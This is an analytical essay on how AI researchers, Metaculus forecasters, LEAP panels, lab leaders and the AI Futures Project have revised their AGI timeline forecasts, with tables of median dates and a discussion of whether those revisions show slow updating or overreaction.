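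By Alexander's count, the 2016 panel was too early on six milestones and too late on six. The 2022 panel gave similar waiting times, even for tasks that AI was about to master or had already mastered. An AI system called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected AI to play well enough to win the tournament in 2027. It expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm, in 2025, although AI had done so in 2021.

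Respondents may have assumed that a question about something AI could already do must mean something harder. Alexander answers this well by pointing to five more milestones, which AI had not yet reached, so respondents had no such reason to misread the questions. The panel expected these to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey closed.

A computer-vision researcher who hasn't heard that AI beat poker champions can't take it into account, however open-minded she is. If researchers are slow to change their minds because they miss results like this, that would also explain why ChatGPT had such a large effect, since everyone in the field heard about it and could try it.

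The researchers had already changed their minds a great deal about mathematics before ChatGPT. The 2016 panel expected that by 2066 AI would prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal, and the 2022 panel expected this by 2037. The expected date for AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam competition, an annual contest for undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027.

### Metaculus from GPT-3 to 2026

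The platform's forecasts have swung much more. The table gives its median dates, at various times, for the weakly general system and for general AI. The two dates for 2020 come from Alexander's history of the first question.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2055 | | |
| After GPT-3, 2020 | 2033 | | GPT-3 |
| October 2022 | | 2039 | PaLM and Gato |
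| 2023 | January 2026 | | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Early 2025 | | 2031 | First reasoning models |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos preview |

After GPT-3, Metaculus users cut more than 20 years from the date for the weaker system, then gradually added about 15 back. The date fell sharply again in April 2022, just after Google published a paper on PaLM. This language model used much the same methods as GPT-3 with more computing power and did better, as the known scaling laws predicted. A month later DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Forecasters who commented at the time said PaLM's results were predictable but had removed a doubt about whether scaling would keep working.

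Metaculus users took in the news from spring 2022 within weeks, and according to Alexander, ChatGPT and GPT-4 then had little effect on their forecast. ESPAI's researchers took between a few months and a year and a half. They answered the 2022 survey between June and August, just after PaLM and Gato, and still said 2060. Their forecast changed only after the public had seen ChatGPT.

The reasoning models of late 2024 don't seem to have had a lasting effect on the forecast date for general AI, which was 2031 in early 2025 but then moved later for most of the year. Between February and the middle of 2026, the date moved about two and a half years earlier, while coding agents were spreading quickly and Anthropic was previewing Mythos.

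Alexander's history also complicates the finding that Metaculus gave later dates than researchers in 2020. He says forecasts on its AGI questions ranged from the late 2030s to the early 2040s that year, when researchers' estimate was about 2060. 80,000 Hours says Metaculus put AGI 50 years away. Both accounts could be right, because the forecast on one question moved by more than 20 years during 2020. If so, Metaculus may have given later dates than researchers for only a few months.

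The Metaculus date can also change without anybody changing their mind. The main question had 314 forecasters in October 2022 and about 1,900 by 2026. If every early forecaster had stuck to 2039 and the newcomers had all said 2030, the median would have fallen to 2030. Some forecasts on the platform are also old. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, hadn't updated his forecast for about two years when he revisited it in April and May 2022. In a comment that Alexander quotes, Kokotajlo explains that his date had moved mainly because he thought the question through again. He adds that big releases often prompt people to do this, so a forecast can jump after a release that contained little news.

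### Asking the same people twice

LEAP avoids the problem of changing samples. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same question about AI's impact on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points, the superforecasters' by 0.39 and the public's by 0.07.

At those rates, experts would take almost four years to move up one level, such as from electricity (8) to agriculture (9). Superforecasters would take about two years, and the public more than ten.

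The small average changes hide larger individual ones. Over nine months of rapid AI progress, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% became much more impressed by AI's prospects, moving up by more than a point, and 11% became much less impressed, moving down by more than a point. Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people remember exactly how they spread their probabilities over a scale nine months earlier. But it suggests that the experts' average moves slowly partly because they interpret the same news in opposite ways, not only because they resist changing their minds.

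The experts also came to agree more. The share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level for AI grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but by spring 2026 their most common choice was also "technology of the century".

### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

LEAP's forecasts of specific results test more directly whether its experts are keeping up with AI progress. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

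Progress that the experts had expected to take five years came almost at once, but the set had only 15 problems. A reader of the Institute's post commented that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that the four best earlier models had solved one each, or three in total because of overlap. Going from three problems to five is a much smaller step than it looks in percentages. With 15 problems, the standard error on a score of 33% is about 12 percentage points, so the experts' forecasts were too slow, but perhaps by less than five years.

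The time-horizon forecasts are harder to excuse. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate, on METR's measure. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Mythos preview's rating on 8 May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast and close to the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

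A rise in the horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. Two weeks before the survey opened, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had shortened their own estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. METR's data were public, so LEAP's experts could have made the same revision.

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. LEAP's median expert had given AI a 60% chance of solving one of these problems, or substantially helping to, by 2040, and ESPAI's respondents had expected a solution in about 2054. Even the most confident quarter of LEAP's experts started at 81%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

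A 60% chance by 2040 allows for success in 2026, so the LEAP forecast wasn't simply wrong. If the median expert thought the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years implies about 8% by November 2026. The same calculation gives about 14% for someone who said 81% and about 3% for someone who said 30%. But the experts also underestimated progress on the programming benchmark and on METR's tasks, and they probably weren't just unlucky every time.

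Lab leaders, by contrast, were mostly a little too optimistic in Todd's scoring of forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026. A reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. A group that expects slightly faster progress than actually occurs has little reason to move its dates earlier when AI improves quickly. Lab leaders may therefore look steadier than the other groups without being any better at changing their minds.

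### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasters' reasons for changing their dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later after publishing the "AI 2027" scenario in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Growth in METR's time horizon was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether it was compared with the trajectory the forecasters had intended or the one they had plotted by mistake. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, the step from full automation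 of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Seven weeks later, the same forecasters moved their dates earlier. The table shows how their median dates changed for an "Automated Coder", the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

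| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives several reasons for the April revision. METR had published a new version of its measurements that showed a faster trend, and new models had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

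A simple extrapolation from 1.5 hours, with 2,000 working hours in a year, gives an estimate of how much each reason moves the date. Reaching three years of work takes about 12 doublings. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to four brings the date forward by 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward another six months. The project's own model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half in all. So most of the change came from measurements, and a smaller part came from one person's impression of one model.

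By August the forecasters had a second method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. They subtract one, so that zero means no help, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

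The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well, and a forecaster could move her date by more than two years by trusting one study over another. Anthropic's staff surveys, after an adjustment for an unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower limit for current uplift. With that starting value, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

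Lifland and colleagues also estimated that progress had reached 70–90% of the scenario's pace by then, up from 65% in February. In November, they and several other forecasters moved their dates earlier again in response to METR's report on Anthropic.

### Learning or overreaction

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, sees this sort of revision as a sign of a problem. He compares talk about the dangers of AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually repeats. He guessed that by 2028 people would be saying that AGI was a little further off than they had thought, but still just around the corner. If 2028 felt basically the same as June 2025, he wanted them to reconsider their focus on doom.

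With about a year to go, that condition looks unlikely to be met. Since June 2025, AI has become able to prove famous conjectures. Kokotajlo's and Metaculus's median dates also moved earlier in 2026, after moving later in 2025. Valentine was still right to name a year in advance, because people can explain away almost any evidence if they have never said what would change their minds.

Frequently changing a forecast isn't a fault in itself. A forecaster who has made full use of what she knows shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go. If she expects to raise her probability next month, she should raise it today. Repeated revisions in one direction therefore suggest that she is reacting too slowly to new information, and repeated reversals suggest that she is reacting too strongly.

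Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability *p* that AGI will arrive by a fixed year. If her probabilities are sound, the squares of all her changes until the answer is known should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Someone who starts at 50% should expect a total of 0.25. If she goes up to 80%, back to 50% and up to 80% again, her total reaches 0.27 before the question is resolved. Any one forecaster can exceed the expected total by chance, so testing whether forecasts are sound requires many questions.

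Median dates need more careful interpretation, because even an unbiased forecaster's date can move later by up to a year per year when nothing happens. Metaculus's date for general AI moved about two years later in the first ten months of 2025, and the passage of time accounts for less than half of that. Some of the rest was probably a response to disappointing SWE-bench scores, which were real evidence of slower progress. By mid-2026 the forecast was slightly earlier than it had been at the start of 2025. This suggests that users had overreacted somewhat, although the 2026 models were also real evidence for an earlier date.

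The swing after GPT-3 is harder to defend. Alexander concludes that users over-updated on GPT-3, then added 15 years back "for approximately no reason". Adding the years back was the mistake, and Alexander seems right that there was little reason for it. But the claim that users over-updated has aged badly, because GPT-3 moved the forecast to 2033 and the forecast for the same question is now even earlier, at September 2027.

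The researchers' record looks more like slow updating. Their date for AGI has moved earlier in each published round, and apparently does so again in the new one. LEAP's experts also keep underestimating how much AI will progress in the next year. Anyone who had noticed this could have predicted which way the next revision would go.

Once researchers react, though, they change their forecasts about as quickly as Metaculus users. The percentage change in the expected wait is a better comparison than the change in years, because a date in the 2040s has much more room to move than one in the early 2030s. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers shortened their expected wait from 37 years to 24, or by about a third. Metaculus users shortened theirs from about 17 years in October 2022 to about six in early 2025, or by roughly 40% every 14 months.

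Researchers probably don't just follow Metaculus a few years behind. If they did, a survey in 2026 should give a date that Metaculus gave in 2022 or 2023, somewhere in the 2030s, but LEAP's experts said the 2050s. They may be unusually sceptical, but the delay would still have to be far longer than the one in 2022 and 2023 to explain that date. More likely, they disagree with Metaculus users about something that recent models haven't settled, such as whether AI that excels at mathematics and programming will soon be able to do every other job.
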